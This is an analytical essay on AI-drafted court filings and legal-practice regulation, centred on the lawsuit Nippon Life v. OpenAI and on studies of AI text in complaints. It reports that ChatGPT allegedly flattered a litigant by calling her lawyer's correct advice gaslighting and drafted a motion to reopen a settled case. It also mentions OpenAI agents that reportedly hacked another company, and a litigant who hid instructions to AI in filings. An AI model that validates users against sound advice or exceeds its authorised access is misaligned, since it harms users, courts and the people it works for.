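Some states permit legal software that meets certain conditions. Since 2016, North Carolina has allowed websites to generate legal documents from a customer's answers. A lawyer licensed in the state must have reviewed each template. The provider must have a process for handling complaints and may not disclaim liability or limit what a customer can recover. The statute suits fixed templates, but a lawyer cannot review in advance every document that an agent might write.

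In 2020, Utah's Supreme Court took a broader approach by creating a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which approved companies may offer services that the usual rules forbid. Participants report data so the regulator can check for harm to consumers. England licensed Garfield.Law as a law firm, so named solicitors remain accountable. New York may become stricter. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that when Nippon Life sued OpenAI, legislators there were advancing a bill to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and to let affected users sue.

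### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre settled a claim for long-term disability benefits in January 2024, and the court dismissed her case with prejudice, meaning she could not bring it again. About a year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he explained that she could not. Nippon Life, the insurer, alleges that she uploaded his messages to ChatGPT, asked whether he was "gaslighting" her, and got a reply that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and filed a motion, drafted by ChatGPT, to reopen the case.

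The judge denied the motion on 13 February 2025. The litigant had started a new lawsuit against another insurer the day before, according to The National Law Review. She filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in the old case, according to a complaint quoted in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. Kalish counts more than 60 filings across the two lawsuits, including one with a fabricated citation.

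Nippon sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago in March 2026, seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. Nippon claims that ChatGPT practised law without authorisation, led Dela Torre to break the settlement, and aided her abuse of the court process (Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire*). In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026)). The case was still pending on 9 October, and no court had decided whether any of the claims was valid.

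A weakness of Nippon's claim about unauthorised practice is that it relies only on Illinois's general statute against unlicensed practice. Kalish considers the obvious fit to be a 1917 Illinois statute that bars corporations from providing legal services. If Nippon loses this claim, another plaintiff could still try the 1917 statute.

The other two claims depend on knowledge and intent. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT predicts text and can have neither. This is compatible with the company's praise of ChatGPT as a tool that improves access to justice, since a tool can be useful without intending anything, but Kalish thinks OpenAI wants to "have its cake and eat it too". Nippon's better argument is about OpenAI itself, which it says trained the model to behave this way and knew of the conversations from monitoring chats. Even if OpenAI's systems scanned those chats, Nippon would probably need more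 evidence to prove that anyone at the company knew about this settlement.

Nippon has also pointed to OpenAI's report on a group of its agents that hacked into another company. OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal and as knowing certain things. This wording is weak evidence about a chatbot's conversation with one user at least a year earlier, and engineers often use such words without making a legal claim about intent.

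Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that this is a case about product design. It holds that accuracy and disclaimers matter less than whether the designers built a system that can go from giving legal information to giving legal advice. This argument would be stronger against the provider of an agent. Dela Torre apparently decided to file each paper herself, but if software had chosen and filed the next motion each time she lost, its provider could hardly blame her for every filing.

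### How much AI text reaches the courts

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, randomly sampled 200 complaints from federal civil cases for each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text.

| Year of filing | Complaints tested | Flagged as containing AI text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 800 | 1 | 0.1% |
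| 2023 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 200 | 21 | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | 200 | 36 | 18.0% |

With only 200 complaints a year, the true share for early 2026 could plausibly be from 13% to 24%, but the increase is far too large to be due to chance. The detector flagged only one complaint from before 2023, which suggests that it rarely mistakes ordinary legal writing for AI text. This largely answers an objection in Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, that the accuracy benchmark Shah and Levy cite for Pangram did not cover legal text. The error rate could still be higher today if people have begun to write more like chatbots.

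The detector can miss AI text that someone has paraphrased, so the true share may be higher. It cannot show whether a lawyer or a litigant used the AI, whether the citations are real, or whether the claim has merit. A flagged complaint is also not evidence that an agent was used, because a person may have copied text from a chatbot and filed it by hand.

The sample behind the 18% figure included complaints by lawyers, although Georgetown Law and Kalish both describe the figure as a share of self-represented filings. The sample came from a public archive supplied mostly by lawyers, journalists and researchers, which contains disproportionately few self-represented cases. If people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, the share among self-represented filings is higher than 18%.

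Court records give clearer evidence that more people are suing without a lawyer. People without a lawyer, excluding prisoners, brought or defended about 11% of federal civil cases for two decades and 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Georgetown Law suggests that household debt and weaker federal enforcement could explain much of the increase. Debt seems a poor explanation, because people who fall behind on debts usually become defendants, while almost all the growth was among plaintiffs. Cuts to federal enforcement in 2025 may have added to the increase, but it was already under way in 2024. AI probably contributed, though Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that it caused the increase.

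### Better access, higher costs

One argument for AI help is that many people now get little help with legal problems. Low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, with 92% of their civil legal problems, according to a figure quoted in *From Process to Evidence*. A lawyer may cost more than a claim as small as the tenant's $1,200 deposit is worth. Bloomberg Government reported that Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, told a conference she had seen better pleadings and more informed responses from self-represented litigants, but also invented cases.

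Shah and Levy found that settlements within 180 days in self-represented cases rose from about 390 a quarter before ChatGPT to more than 900 by mid-2025. The share of cases that settled also rose, from about 20% to 23%. Many of the new claims therefore had some value to the people who brought them, but a settlement does not prove that a claim was valid. Employers' lawyers told Bloomberg Government that large volumes of AI-assisted filings lengthen cases and raise their settlement value, so some defendants may be paying to avoid the cost of replying.

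*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) distinguishes access to drafting from effective access, meaning a real chance of a remedy. Cohen-Sasson studied 12,842 self-represented complaints in civil rights and some other federal cases, using sentence length and vocabulary to identify likely AI drafting. Among complaints that did not use a court form, the likely AI-drafted ones contained about a third more legal citations than the others. Yet judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and they were no more likely to win.

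The higher dismissal rate does not show that AI made the complaints worse, because AI may have encouraged people with weaker claims to file, and the figures leave out cases that were still open. The finding is consistent with Shah and Levy's conclusion that overall outcomes have changed little. Complaints likely drafted by AI made up about 18% of the finished cases that Cohen-Sasson compared, so their extra dismissals would raise the overall rate by little more than one percentage point.

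A user who files a valid claim in the wrong form may lose on the merits and be unable to sue again. Courts and opponents also bear a burden. In the courts that Shah and Levy could examine, docket entries made in the first six months of self-represented cases had risen by 158% by mid-2025. Cases did not take longer, so judges and clerks were apparently doing more work in the same time.

Courts have started to bar the heaviest users of AI from filing without a lawyer. On 18 November 2026, Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal banned Willie Joe Jones, a disbarred lawyer with a fraud conviction, from filing for himself in his case. The clerk must now reject his filings unless a Florida lawyer in good standing signs them. *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026) reports that Jones had filed more than 70 documents in a trial court since April 2025, many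 of them written with AI. The judges called abusive AI filing "a serious threat to the orderly administration of justice".

Jones is an unusual case because someone with his legal training would have trouble claiming he didn't know the rules. Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, took a similar step against Sauve, who was living in his car. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports that Sauve used ChatGPT and Claude to prepare a complaint and added 50 other filings. Schiltz dismissed the case and ordered that any future filings from Sauve be shredded without notice.

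Orders like these protect the court from bad filings but may also block valid ones. If Jones has a sound ground for appeal and cannot find a lawyer in time, he may lose the appeal. The orders also come late. Jones filed his 70 documents at a rate of fewer than four a month, while an agent could file 70 in an afternoon.

### Safeguards that keep the courts open

Limiting how much a litigant can file is less drastic than requiring a lawyer. A judge could allow a litigant one pending motion at a time, or require permission for each new one. California already requires people its courts have declared vexatious litigants to get a judge's approval before starting another case without a lawyer. The Connecticut judge who sanctioned Matthew Elliott for hiding instructions to AI revoked his access to electronic filing but still let him file on paper. Paper filing would slow an agent down considerably,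 but it is hard on a litigant who is disabled or lives far from the courthouse.

Courts could also check citations when they receive a filing. Conventional software can detect many citations to nonexistent cases, and the clerk could send the litigant a list and allow a week for corrections. The original filing date should stand, so that an invented citation in a notice or complaint does not make the litigant miss a deadline. Some litigants would probably rely on the court to check their citations, so a judge should still be able to penalise repeated errors.

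Providers are better able than their customers to prevent mistakes with binding acts. Before an agent files, serves, settles or dismisses anything, it should show the user the exact document and explain the main consequence in plain words. For a second voluntary dismissal, the message could be "You will probably never be able to sue over this again." The agent should also ask about earlier lawsuits and settlements before it drafts a new claim. Those questions might not have stopped Dela Torre, whose lawyer had already told her the case was over, but software that repeated his warning would at least not have encouraged her.

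North Carolina's ban on disclaiming liability would be worth extending to agents that file documents. It gives users someone to seek compensation from and gives providers a reason to test their products. Some providers would raise prices or stop offering the service, so a state could begin with small claims, where losses are limited. It could also collect results, as Utah does.

Litigants can also pay a lawyer for only the riskiest step. Michael Ansell, who represents workers, told Bloomberg Government that many clients now want him only to review and revise documents, which he suspects AI wrote. Half an hour at $300 an hour would cost the tenant $150 and is best used before filing the claim or accepting an offer.
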